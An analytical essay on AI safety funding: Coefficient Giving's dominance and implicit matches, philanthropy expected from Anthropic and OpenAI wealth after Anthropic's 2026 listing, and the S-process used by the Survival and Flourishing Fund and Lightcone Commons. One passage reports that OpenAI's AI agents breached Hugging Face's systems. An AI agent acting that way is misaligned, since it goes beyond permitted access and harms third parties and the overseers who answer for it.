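The multiple could come from grants that Good Ventures declines and no one else has funded. Suppose Good Ventures funds the grants it is willing to make from best to worst, and its budget runs out at grants that do one unit of good per dollar. Five of the grants it declines, at $10 million each, might do 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 units per dollar. The first outside donor to give $10 million could fund the best of these and do five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures does with its last grant. If each later donor funds the best one left, the fifth does no more good per dollar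 than Good Ventures does with that last grant.

The advantage in this model comes entirely from Good Ventures' limits. If an outside donor pays for a grant that Good Ventures would have made anyway, the donation only frees Good Ventures' money for the next grant on its list, which is worth one unit per dollar.

Grantees' own limits can have a similar effect. Many of Coefficient's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. If a group will accept no more than half its budget from Good Ventures and has reached that limit, a new dollar from elsewhere lets it accept another from Good Ventures, so its budget can grow by two dollars. Coefficient calls this an implicit match, and has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches.

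The match is worth less than double, however, because Good Ventures' dollar would have done some good elsewhere. If the group does v units of good per dollar, the outsider's dollar adds 2v from the extra work and costs the one unit that Good Ventures would have bought with its own dollar. The net gain is 2v − 1. It equals 2 when v is 1.5, and 5 when v is 3. A grantee only moderately better than Good Ventures' weakest grant could therefore account for the whole range that Coefficient claims. (This is an illustration. Coefficient did not publish a calculation with its claim.)

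The other two reasons don't produce a multiple in this way. The field's small size is a reason to add money to grants that Good Ventures already makes, which yields about one unit per dollar. Correcting the blind spots might be worth far more than five units, but a donor can't do that by choosing from a list drawn up by people who have those blind spots.

It is also unclear how anyone would measure the multiple. For goals such as reducing the chance of a catastrophe, Coefficient Giving finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less useful and relies more on qualitative comparison and ranking. The range of two to five is best read as the impression of people who have looked at many grants. They were also trying to attract donors when they published it, though they charge nothing for their advice.

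The multiple should shrink as outside donors fill the gaps. Reid makes the same point about global health, where more funding lowers the value of the next grant. If Good Ventures lifted one of its exclusions, the advantage in that category could disappear within a few months.

Good Ventures' own growth has the opposite effect. Coefficient made the claim in 2025, and it expected to commit nearly three times as much to its main AI safety work in 2026. If the extra spending reduced the good done by Good Ventures' last dollar from 1 unit to 0.5, a declined grant worth 3 units per dollar would go from three times as good as that last dollar to six times as good, while doing exactly as much good as before. A donor in late 2026 can't tell from the 2025 figure whether the opportunities have become better or worse, and would need to ask which grants are still unfunded.

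### Who keeps the decision

As of October 2025, Coefficient typically advised AI donors individually instead of creating pooled funds for them. It said its partnerships team was advising more than 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety and security. The reason, which concerned policy groups, was that ten donors who pool their money look like one funder instead of ten.

Six weeks later, Coefficient opened its AI programme to pooled money. The two positions are in some tension, but Coefficient did not stop advising donors. In its launch essay, it kept the option of individual lists of grants for areas where diversifying the sources of money seems especially important. A donor interested in AI can therefore choose either route, but how much money goes through each is not public.

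Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* mentions a private donor who works with the staff on AI safety and farm animal welfare and chooses what to fund "on a grant-by-grant basis". Such donors receive recommendations every month, quarter or year. They can pay the grantees themselves or leave the contracts, payments and reporting to Coefficient. Its services are for people giving at least $250,000 a year. It also refers donors to pooled funds run by others, such as Longview and AISTOF.

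The table compares these arrangements with matching and with co-funding, in which two funders each pay part of the cost of one project.

| Arrangement | Who proposes the grant | Who decides | What an outside donor can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Coefficient's staff | Coefficient's staff | To join, or to give again |
| Advice | Coefficient's staff | The donor | Any grant on the list |
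| Matching | Whoever offers the match | Each funder, for its own money | The grant, which also stops the match |
| Co-funding | Either funder, or the grantee | Each funder, for its own money | Its own share of the cost |

Donors who take advice can reject any grant the staff recommend, but that does little to help a group the staff leave off their list. Donors are free to fund such a group, but those who knew how to find and assess one would have less need of an adviser. If 20 donors choose from similar lists, they may well pick different grants, but a group on none of the lists will get nothing from them.

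A formal match gives an outside donor more leverage, because each dollar they give brings in another. It also gives them a reason to prefer grantees that Coefficient already likes. Suppose a donor thinks an unmatched group does 1.5 times as much good per dollar as a matched one. A donor who simply counts the dollars reaching each group would still choose the matched group, because it gets two dollars for each one they give.

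Co-funding can lead two funders to make separate decisions about a project, as long as the second funder investigates it too. The Livelihood Impact Fund, for example, joins Coefficient selectively on grants for global aid policy, so it must be turning some down. If a co-funder relies on the first funder's investigation, the grantee gains a second source of money but has passed only one assessment.

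### A weaker hold or a longer reach

More donors could weaken Good Ventures' influence over Coefficient Giving, or they could let Coefficient's team decide where more money goes. The difference matters to groups that Coefficient has turned down, such as the four interpretability researchers whose first approach has failed.

If Coefficient's staff like the researchers' new plan but Good Ventures won't pay for it, the staff can recommend it to outside donors, so Good Ventures' refusal no longer decides whether the plan gets funded. GiveWell had a similar freedom in its early partnership with Good Ventures, but it was less useful because there were few other large donors to turn to.

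If Coefficient's staff think the plan is weak, new donors there make no difference. The investigator won't fund it from the pool or put it on any donor's list, and the researchers will have to find a grantmaker elsewhere. This is probably the more common kind of rejection, because a group has to convince the investigator before any donor hears about it.

Outside donors might also help indirectly, by giving the staff another source of money if Good Ventures stopped funding a whole subject. So far they seem to give too little for that, having supplied about a fifth of Coefficient's money in 2025 and probably a smaller share in AI. Open Philanthropy stated in May 2025 that Tuna and Moskovitz were still covering the organisation's operating costs. Outsiders receive its advice free. Unless that has changed, the people who choose the grants depend on one couple for their salaries and for most of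 the money they give away. A few very rich new donors could reduce that dependence, particularly if they paid for staff or asked for seats on the boards.

New donors may bring their own limits. In Coefficient Giving's annual letter, chief executive Alexander Berger wrote that he expects a "natural and somewhat appropriate temptation" towards caution as the organisation works with more donors. He wants to protect its willingness to make bets that look strange. If a pooled fund avoids grants that would embarrass any of its members, each new member removes some options. Good Ventures' exclusions also still apply to its own money. Separate lists avoid most of this problem, because a donor who dislikes a grant can leave it to someone else.

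Donors' accounts suggest they come to Coefficient for its judgment. Anna McKelvey, who joined the lead-exposure fund, told the Associated Press that she and her husband give mainly through collaborative funds: "We don’t have to reinvent any wheels." Liz Givens, Coefficient's director of partnerships, described typical partners as people with big ambitions who don't necessarily want to build a foundation or a large team. These are good reasons to share a grantmaker, but sharing one means fewer separate funding decisions in the field for the same amount of money.

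Whether the field loses anything when donors join the fund depends on what they would have done otherwise. Coefficient says donors often tell it that they don't give more because they doubt they can find outstanding opportunities. If a donor would have kept the money, joining the fund adds to the field's budget without reducing its independence. But if the donor would have hired a grantmaker with different views, researchers Coefficient rejects have one fewer place to apply. The largest donors are the most likely to have hired their own grantmaker, since they can easily afford a staff.

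Coefficient can also spread decisions by giving its own money to other grantmakers, as it has done on a large scale outside AI. In 2022 it awarded $150 million for organisations such as the Gates Foundation to make grants in areas they knew better than it did. Of its new commitments to GiveWell, $2 billion is for malaria grants that GiveWell will make itself. The known examples in AI safety are much smaller, such as the $12 million that FAR.AI passes on to academics and independent researchers.

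## Expected giving from Anthropic and OpenAI wealth

More donors will soon be able to afford their own grantmakers. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 made its founders and many of its staff very rich, and the OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI. The shares these people and organisations have promised or set aside for public benefit are worth hundreds of billions of dollars, while the main AI safety funders expect to give $1.9 billion in 2026. However, some of the new donors have only promised to give, and many may prefer other causes.

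### Four pools of money

The table separates the money by legal form and by who decides how to spend it. The values for Anthropic use its offer price of $83 a share.

| Pool | Approximate value | Legal form | Who chooses the grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | $112 billion | Personal promises, revocable | Each founder |
| Employees' gifts and the company match | Perhaps $100 billion, including pledges | DAFs, irrevocable once given | Employees, by recommendation |
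| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Company wholly owned by Anthropic | Anthropic, which had named no overseers by late October 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $130 billion | Nonprofit | The foundation |

The co-founders' pledge is the least binding. Each of the seven has promised to give away 80% of their equity. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, puts each founder's stake at about $19.9 billion at the offer price, so the promises total roughly $112 billion. Anthropic's registration statement describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*). The timing, amounts and recipients are still undecided.

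The founders would lose little power by keeping the promise, however. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for a special share, held by a company that the seven founders own together. The share carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. Founders often keep stock because they fear losing control, and this arrangement removes that reason.

Anthropic employees have already given away some of their shares, and the company adds to what they give. Early hires could give up to half of their stock, with Anthropic adding three shares for each one given. Later hires get one share for each one they give, on up to a quarter of their stock. An early employee with 100,000 shares, worth $8.3 million at the offer price, could give 50,000 to a donor-advised fund. Anthropic would add 150,000, bringing the account to $16.6 million, twice the value of her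 original stake. A later hire with the same stake could build an account of $4.15 million. Other shareholders bear the cost, which appeared in Anthropic's accounts as a non-cash expense, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

Anthropic says its earlier pledges and its new fund would together commit about 20% of its shares to public benefit, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). The fund accounts for 5% and the founders' pledge for about 8%, which leaves about 7%, or $100 billion, for employees and the match. Because the 20% is rounded, the true figure could easily be $70 billion or $125 billion, and some of it may still be only promised.

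This pool could also add the most decision-makers. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that roughly half of its employees take part in donation matching. With a staff of about 5,300, that would be some 2,600 people, each of whom in effect chooses the grants from their own account. But they have demanding jobs and can hand the choice to someone else. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* names Coefficient Giving, Longview, Astralis and the Effective Institutions Project as organisations that could choose for them.

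Anthropic owns the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company chose a limited liability company over a 501(c)(3) charity so that it could switch between forms of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people. Anthropic ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or politics. According to Faisal, the fund has received 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price.

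The fund can also grow faster than the company, because the board may add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $75 billion at that value. If the company's value then rose by half to $2.25 trillion and the board added the full 2%, the stake would more than double to $157.5 billion.

Independent safety groups may receive little of this. Anthropic says it keeps its safety and interpretability research in the company because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit. Its main example of what the fund might do is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The fund is also less separate from the founders than the table suggests. Zinner (2026) notes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the founders' special share is enough to elect three of Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term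 Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, elects the other four.

The OpenAI Foundation already owns its shares, so its funding doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise. Olson puts its 26% stake at about $130 billion, which values OpenAI at about $500 billion, and adds that the foundation can appoint OpenAI's board. The foundation planned to spend $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, or about 0.8% of the stake. Private foundations must distribute 5% a year, which would be $6.5 billion on a stake of this size.

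Only part of the $1 billion is for AI safety. Manifund estimates that part at $250 million. The foundation's figure of more than $130 million is for AI resilience, a broader category. If half of that $130 million went towards making AI models safe, that would be $65 million, about what the Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended for 2026.

At these values, the four pools hold about $410 billion. The main AI safety funders' total expected giving for 2026 is less than half a percent of that. This is why even cautious people expect the field's finances to change. But most of the $410 billion is in shares that their owners can't yet sell or haven't yet given away.

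### When the money can move

After a listing, a lock-up agreement stops insiders from selling their shares for a set period, so that heavy selling doesn't push down the price. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

Staff can sell their shares only in stages. Fore reports that staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% once Anthropic has published its results for 2026, bringing the total to 45%. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) says further batches follow roughly every two weeks after each earnings report over the next year, until everyone is free to sell. Staff who want to give away most of their stock may therefore have to wait until well after the spring.

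But the lock-up doesn't fully explain why so little money has appeared. MarketWatch counts up to 315 million shares that directors, officers, staff and former staff could sell on the first day. At the offer price, they were worth $26 billion, 14 times what the main AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. Anthropic had already let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, and Transformer noted reports that would-be buyers were struggling to find employees willing to sell.

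People who expect the shares to rise have a reason to wait, even if they intend to give. Donor-advised funds make waiting easy because they have no payout deadline. US tax law also gives people with sudden fortunes a reason to spread out their gifts. It generally limits the deduction for appreciated shares given to public charities to 30% of the donor's income in a given year, and the donor can carry the excess forward for only five years.

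Beliefs about AI could instead lead donors to give sooner. A donor who thinks the next few years will be decisive has little reason to leave money in an account until 2040. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that the sense of "extreme peril" around AI should make these donors act more urgently than earlier generations of the newly rich. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund company Daffy, says people working in AI are already giving. Daffy is one of Anthropic's partners, so Nash has a business interest in this claim.

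In early reports, many Anthropic employees put family homes and help for relatives first, and some are looking into gifts worth millions, according to New York Times reporting relayed in *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth* (Kanchwala, 2026). The one large gift that officials have announced is unrelated to AI safety. On November 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that at least one Anthropic co-founder would donate within weeks to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

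### From $112 billion to a year of grants

Successive discounts reduce a pledge of this size to a much smaller yearly sum. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody knows what the founders will do.

If the founders honour half of their $112 billion pledge, $56 billion goes to charity. If a fifth of that is for AI safety, the field gets $11.2 billion in total. If the founders pay out 10% of that in the first year, grants come to about $1.1 billion. If the share price then stays flat and they keep paying out 10% of what remains each year, annual grants would shrink by a tenth each year.

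That is twice what the main AI safety funders gave in 2025 ($566 million), about 60% of what they expect to give in 2026, and slightly more than Coefficient Giving expects to give that year. The table changes one factor at a time and keeps the other three at their starting values.

| Factor | Starting value | Low value | Yearly grants | High value | Yearly grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the pledge | $112 billion | $38 billion | $0.4 billion | $162 billion | $1.6 billion |
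| Part honoured | One half | One tenth | $0.2 billion | Nine tenths | $2.0 billion |
| Part for AI safety | One fifth | One twentieth | $0.3 billion | One half | $2.8 billion |
| Paid out each year | 10% | 2% | $0.2 billion | 24% | $2.7 billion |

No single factor settles the matter, but together the four factors produce a wide range. The founders would give AI safety between about $4 million a year, with all four at their low values, and $17 billion a year, with all four at their high values. The low figure is roughly as much as the small Long-Term Future Fund and its successor give.

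The range for the pledge's value comes from prices investors paid or valuations they accepted during 2026. In March, Transformer valued the pledge at $37.8 billion, using a funding round that had priced Anthropic at $380 billion. By October, it was worth nearly $80 billion at the latest private price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). At the IPO offer price, it was worth $112 billion. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and fell below $83 within a week (Terrats, 2026, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, Fortune). By December 4, they were trading at roughly $120, about 45% above the offer price (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, Fortune, 2026). That made the pledge worth about $162 billion.

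It is harder to judge how much of the pledge the founders will honour. Soskis thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". David Callahan, founder of the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that many of the very rich give little early on because they are busy and choosing what to fund takes time. He still expects Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually, since they would otherwise have to leave their children billions. His view supports assuming that the founders will honour a large share of the pledge but pay out little of it each year, at least at first.

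One fifth for AI safety is a smaller share than in Coefficient's own giving, where AI safety is expected to receive about half of the $2 billion Coefficient gives away in 2026. Anthropic's founders presumably care about AI safety too, but they may feel their company already does that work, and some groups won't take their money. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that it accepts no donations from AI companies or their executives. Such a group gains nothing directly from the founders' wealth, but it might benefit if other funders had more to spare.

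The payout range runs from 2% to 23.8%, the average for donor-advised funds in the 2020 fiscal year. That average may be too high for very large new accounts. The OpenAI Foundation plans to pay out less than 1% of its wealth in 2026, which is below the range.

The same calculation gives a higher figure for employees, because money already in a donor-advised fund can't go back to the donor. If their pool really is $100 billion, all of it in such funds, then a fifth for AI safety and a 10% annual payout would give $2 billion a year, almost twice the figure for the founders, whose pool is slightly larger. Employees' gifts have drawn less attention than the founders' pledge but could easily matter more to the field.

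What the money does to Coefficient's dominance depends on who spends it. Suppose the founders' $1.1 billion had been available on top of all the other money expected in 2026:

| Who would choose the grants | Coefficient's share of the money | Effective number of grantmakers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 71% | 1.9 |
| One new grantmaker | 34% | 3.7 |
| Seven new grantmakers of equal size, one for each founder | 34% | 6.7 |

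Without the extra money, the effective number for 2026 is 3.0. Depending on whom they give through, the founders could more than double that number or undo its whole rise since 2025 with the same gifts. If they didn't give through Coefficient, the other funders could also replace its grants more easily. To do so and keep up their existing grants, those funders would need to give 1.5 times as much as they otherwise would, down from 2.2 times.

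Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, does not expect it to absorb most of the new wealth. Pollard reports that he said in July 2026 that there was "a great deal of room for other organizations and approaches" and that he did not expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". He was talking about philanthropy in general, where Coefficient is one of many funders, but it starts from a much stronger position in AI safety.

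### What the published forecasts assume

Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, published what is still the best-known forecast in a May 2026 blog post. She estimated giving of at least $37 billion a year. Her estimate, which Pollard calls "napkin math", covers every cause, from malaria to animal welfare, and counts what people intend to give.

Berger gives a similar figure, about $40 billion a year in new American philanthropy, and equates it to the yearly spending of four or five Gates Foundations. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes the figure as a modelled projection that depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Only Anthropic had done so by the end of November.

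Both figures require a lot to go right. If Anthropic's founders honoured their pledge in full, and the founders, employees and Public Benefit Fund each paid out 10% of their pools in a year, they would give about $28 billion at the offer price. The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion would bring the total to $29 billion. The remaining $8 billion or more would have to come from OpenAI's staff, from investors, from other AI companies or from higher share prices. At the early December share price, giving from the same four pools would reach about $42 billion.

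Under the earlier discounts, AI safety would get $7.4 billion a year if it received a fifth of Ransohoff's $37 billion, and $3.7 billion if donors also gave only half of what they intended. The lower figure is twice what the main funders expect to give in 2026.

Sceptics have rarely published figures. In December 2025, when people expected Anthropic to list at about $300 billion, some forecasters put total extra giving in the billions of dollars, far below $37 billion a year. The company's value has since risen about fivefold, which explains much of the gap between the forecasts. The rest comes from doubts about whether donors will follow through. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of effective altruism, warned in Transformer that people's values can change once they become rich, and no one can force them to keep a public pledge.

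A sceptic might assume that the founders will honour a tenth of their pledge and pay out 2% of that each year. Charities of all kinds would then get $224 million a year. AI safety's fifth of that would be $45 million, less than the Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended for 2026. This estimate is consistent with every published figure for the founders' wealth.

For the next year or so, the lower forecasts look more plausible. Most staff shares are still locked up, the founders have not said when they will start giving, and new donors need time to find grantmakers or choose projects. The higher forecasts become more plausible over a longer period, because $37 billion a year is a small part of what these companies' shareholders own. Anthropic's employees alone held stock and options worth over $270 billion at the end of the first day of trading (Cameron 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires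 minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). But the longer donors wait, the more their giving depends on how the shares perform.

### One industry behind many donors

Three of the four pools consist of Anthropic shares. *Voluntary, revocable* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that the size of Anthropic's giving depends on its share price. The OpenAI Foundation holds stock in a rival, but investors who lost faith in AI would probably sell shares in both companies.

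Some older funders have also invested in Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor. According to Pollard, a spokesperson told The New York Times that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. If that nonprofit pays for AI safety grants, part of the dominant donor's giving also depends on the value of Anthropic's shares. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt took part in it. If both have kept their shares, the donors behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences have the same exposure.

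Counting funders doesn't capture this risk. Suppose two donors of equal size each have a one in ten chance of losing most of their fortune in a given year. Both would suffer that loss in the same year once in a hundred years if their fortunes are unrelated, but once in ten years if they own the same shares. The effective number of funders is two in either case, but a grantee supported by both is much safer when their fortunes are unrelated.

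Anthropic's shares could fall even if the company does well. MarketWatch expects the end of the lock-up to put pressure on the price, because about 1.6 billion shares become eligible for sale over 76 days and another 1.7 billion shortly after the 2026 results. The offering put only 1.1 billion on the market. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reports that shares in the chipmaker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after its listing, hurting employees who had kept theirs.

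Grants need not fall as much as a donor's wealth does. If OpenAI lost 60% of its value, the foundation's stake would drop from $130 billion to $52 billion, but the foundation could still spend $1 billion a year by raising its payout from 0.8% to 1.9%. Donors who give away a small part of their wealth each year can maintain their grants this way if they are willing to give a larger share. When donors give a fixed percentage, their grants fall in proportion to their wealth. Under the earlier assumptions, a 60% fall in Anthropic's shares would cut the founders' AI safety grants from $1.1 billion a year to about $450 million.

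Stan argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies has come to depend on those companies' valuations. Stan's example is Redwood Research, which gets much of its money from Coefficient. OpenAI called in Redwood to investigate after OpenAI's AI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. How much this dependence matters in a crash would depend on the cause. If shares fell because AI had stopped improving, the field might need less money anyway. But after a disaster caused by an AI system, safety groups would lose funding just as governments and companies wanted more of their work.

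The FTX Future Fund is the precedent people worry about most. It ended when FTX went bankrupt in 2022, and a court later sentenced FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to 25 years in prison for fraud. Some nonprofits had planned around grants that the fund promised but never paid. Others received their grants and then faced demands to return them, known as clawbacks, because a bankrupt company's estate can try to recover earlier payments to repay the people it owes.

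Clawbacks of gifts from Anthropic's staff are unlikely. Jeff Kaufman, who works on biosecurity at SecureBio, told Transformer that employees earned their shares legitimately, so even if the whole AI industry collapsed, grantees wouldn't have to return the donations as they did after FTX. Anthropic also earns revenue from a real product, and as a listed company it has to publish its accounts. In a collapse, its donors would probably lose money over weeks or months, rather than within days as FTX's fund did.

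Having many donors also makes the funding more reliable. The Future Fund had one source of money, whereas thousands of Anthropic employees can each decide when to sell. A donor-advised fund that has already sold its Anthropic shares loses nothing if their price then drops. An employee who sells early gives up possible gains but can make grants that recipients can count on.

In other ways the danger is greater than in 2022. The Future Fund supplied roughly a fifth to a quarter of the AI safety money given that year by the four funders whose totals are known, while the founders' $1.1 billion would make up 38% of the enlarged 2026 total. When FTX failed, grantees could still apply to Open Philanthropy, whose money came from elsewhere. After a crash in AI shares, several funders might cut back at once, so a group that lost one of them would have fewer others to apply to.

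Grantees can make the problem worse by spending expected gifts before they arrive. Suppose a research group with a budget of $2 million hires 20 people in early 2027 because its supporters at Anthropic have said they will give in the summer. If Anthropic's shares lose half their value before then, the supporters may wait for a recovery, but the group must still pay the new salaries. The group would be in much the same position as a nonprofit that had relied on a Future Fund promise, even though nobody had committed fraud and every donor still meant to give.

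## Funds that bring their own decision-makers

Whoever gives away the new AI fortunes will need people to choose the grants. When donors join a pooled fund at Coefficient Giving, one team chooses for all of them. But a single donor can also divide the decisions among many people, as Jaan Tallinn has done for years with his own money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's panels of outside evaluators.

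Those panels use the S-process. Since July 2026, a platform called Lightcone Commons has offered it to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Other funds leave decisions to a small staff, an adviser's clients or individuals with their own budgets. A group that Coefficient has turned down needs to know whether any of these funds could become its main funder.

### How the S-process divides money

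Each evaluator in the S-process estimates how much good another dollar would do at each project, given the funding it already has, instead of voting on projects. The value of another dollar usually falls as a project receives more money.

Suppose the four interpretability researchers want $300,000 for a year's work on their new approach. One evaluator thinks their first $150,000 would do more good than anything else on the list, because it pays for two of them. After that, she thinks another dollar for them is only as good as the first dollar for a think tank in Brussels. She would therefore give the researchers all of a $150,000 budget, but with $250,000 she would divide the other $100,000 between them and the think tank. Her estimates form a funding order, a ranking that works for a budget of any size, so she can write it before she knows how much money she will have.

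Funders write funding orders too, but theirs can include evaluators as well as projects. A funder might direct money through one evaluator until that evaluator's next recommendation looks no better than a colleague's, and then use both. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes an algorithm that alternates between evaluators, each time allotting money according to that evaluator's own estimates.

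When two funders in Lightcone Commons want the same project, they share the cost in proportion to the budgets they have brought to the round. Suppose one has $10 million and would give the project up to $100,000, while the other has $5 million and would give up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so the larger funder pays $66,667 and the smaller pays $33,333. The smaller funder then covers the remaining $50,000 alone, so it pays $83,333 in total, more than the larger funder, because it was willing to give the project more.

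The rule is meant to stop funders from waiting for each other. Oliver Habryka's launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), says that everyone in nonprofit funding wants to be last, because a funder who waits may find the bill already paid. The rule reduces this temptation but doesn't remove it. If the larger funder in the example left the project off its order, the smaller one would pay the full $150,000, the project would be no worse off, and the larger funder would save $66,667. But the smaller funder can react, because whenever one funder changes its budget or order at the end of a round, all the others may change theirs. The round closes only when everyone approves the result.

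At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, nobody can veto a grant that someone else wants to make. Its 2025 round recommended $667,000 for a company called Ovelle Bio, although at least two evaluators publicly disowned the recommendation. A researcher therefore needs only one enthusiastic evaluator with enough money to allocate, even if everyone else on the panel thinks the project is worthless. At Coefficient, by contrast, a grant needs an investigator who likes it and a colleague who agrees.

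On Lightcone Commons, funders pay a fee of 5% on top of their grants, or less if they give large amounts. The evaluator gets 2% ($3,000 for the $150,000 project) and the platform gets 3% ($4,500). An evaluator who directed $5 million would earn $100,000 for at least 60 hours' work in a first round, by Habryka's estimate. An evaluator's fee grows with the sum directed, whether or not the grants turn out well, so evaluators have a financial reason to rank projects in ways that appeal to rich funders. A flat fee would avoid this, but it would pay trusted evaluators the same as those no funder wanted to follow.

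### One donor and twelve evaluators

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $10 million to $20 million in its 2025 round but recommended $34.3 million. It divided its evaluators into three tracks, including a Freedom Track for work that protects liberty and self-government from AI-driven concentrations of power, and a Fairness Track for work that spreads AI's benefits and control more widely. Evaluators often recommended applications from outside their own track. The fund also created a simulated evaluator by averaging the estimates of all twelve evaluators.

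| Evaluators | Expected total | Amount recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track (6 people) | $6–12 million | $15.0 million |
| Freedom Track (3 people) | $2–4 million | $14.0 million |
| Fairness Track (3 people) | $2–4 million | $1.8 million |
| Average of all twelve | none given | $3.6 million |

On average, each Freedom evaluator directed nearly eight times as much money as each Fairness evaluator. Tallinn decides how far to defer to each evaluator. He could also adjust the final amounts, and he can still make grants that the process did not endorse. Even so, the decisions were widely spread. If the evaluators within each track directed equal sums, the round was as dispersed as one with 9.6 equally influential evaluators. Any inequality within the tracks would lower that number.

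The individual grants suggest that spreading decisions changed where the money went. The Freedom evaluators recommended just over $1 million for PIBBSS, a research group that studies intelligence in biological and social systems as well as in machines. The Main Track added $12,000, and the Fairness Track and the simulated average added nothing. The largest sum in the simulated average, $676,000, went to FAR.AI, which already had several major funders. Averaging may favour well-known groups, while individual evaluators take chances on others. But PIBBSS may also have received nothing from the average because the Freedom evaluators had already met its needs.

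The round also funded work outside AI. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), about $2.5 million went to biosecurity, and a few million more went to subjects such as fertility, longevity, forecasting and memetics.

Few of the grants could have funded a large organisation. The biggest, for the AI Futures Project, was $2.0 million. About $9.7 million, or 28% of the total, was in matching pledges, which grantees could collect only by raising money elsewhere. Each applicant chose its own matching rate. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose 25 cents per outside dollar, so it had to raise almost $2.8 million to collect its full $696,000. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) chose a one-to-one match, so it had to raise $1.4 million to collect $1.4 million from the fund. The fund says the pledges are partly meant to make grantees less dependent on its process, an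 unusual aim for a funder that could otherwise have become their main one.

Applicants who accepted a match had a better chance of funding because the algorithm counted the outside money as part of the grant's effect. This overstates the effect if the other donors would have given anyway. Lightcone Commons has dropped the special treatment and lets evaluators judge what a match is worth.

### A second donor and a crowded round

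For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned a main track of $10 million to $20 million with six evaluators, plus two smaller tracks with three evaluators each. The plan capped the three tracks at $28 million in total, but their recommendations came to about $63 million. Tallinn's part was almost exactly the 2025 total, so nearly all of the growth since then came from Moskovitz. Tallinn had shared the process before, with the Future of Life Institute, which joined as a funder in the second half of 2023.

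Moskovitz's contribution gives groups that Coefficient has rejected a second chance at his money, but it barely changes the field. Counting the Survival and Flourishing Fund as ten equal grantmakers instead of one would raise the effective number of grantmakers in 2026 by about 0.01, because Coefficient's share outweighs everything else. If Moskovitz and Tuna instead split a quarter of Coefficient's expected $1 billion equally among ten outside evaluators, the number would rise from 3.0 to 4.9. They could therefore spread out decision-making more than most new donors could, without giving more money.

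They would need evaluators with time to spare, and the 2026 round was already short of them. One person who has evaluated for the fund four times described a surge in applications with no matching increase in time. More than 200 remained after a first filter. The fund asks evaluators for about 30 hours, which allows nine minutes per application if they do nothing else. This evaluator has always spent longer, sometimes several times longer, and still felt badly short of time. The evaluator found it impossible to keep so many applications in mind, and the rules required everyone to return to all of them more than once. The evaluator's overall view of the process was still positive.

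If twelve evaluators each spent 30 hours, they directed about $175,000 per hour of work. A Coefficient investigator may spend one to three months on a single group. Choosing evaluators who already know the field partly makes up for the S-process's shorter reviews, but their knowledge helps least with a group they don't know.

### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons comes from Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the discussion site LessWrong. Its team had helped build the software the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses. At launch, Habryka, the nonprofit's chief executive, published a tentative list of funders for the first round.

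| Funder | Expected contribution |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others put in $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million |
| Anonymous donor | $3 million or more |
| Another anonymous donor | $2 million or more |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $2 million |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | About $2 million |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | About $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | About $100,000 |

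Tallinn and Moskovitz have the same budgets as the two funders in the earlier example. If both wanted the same project, Tallinn would pay two dollars for every dollar from Moskovitz. Moskovitz gives far more to the field overall, but the rule counts only the money each funder brings to the round.

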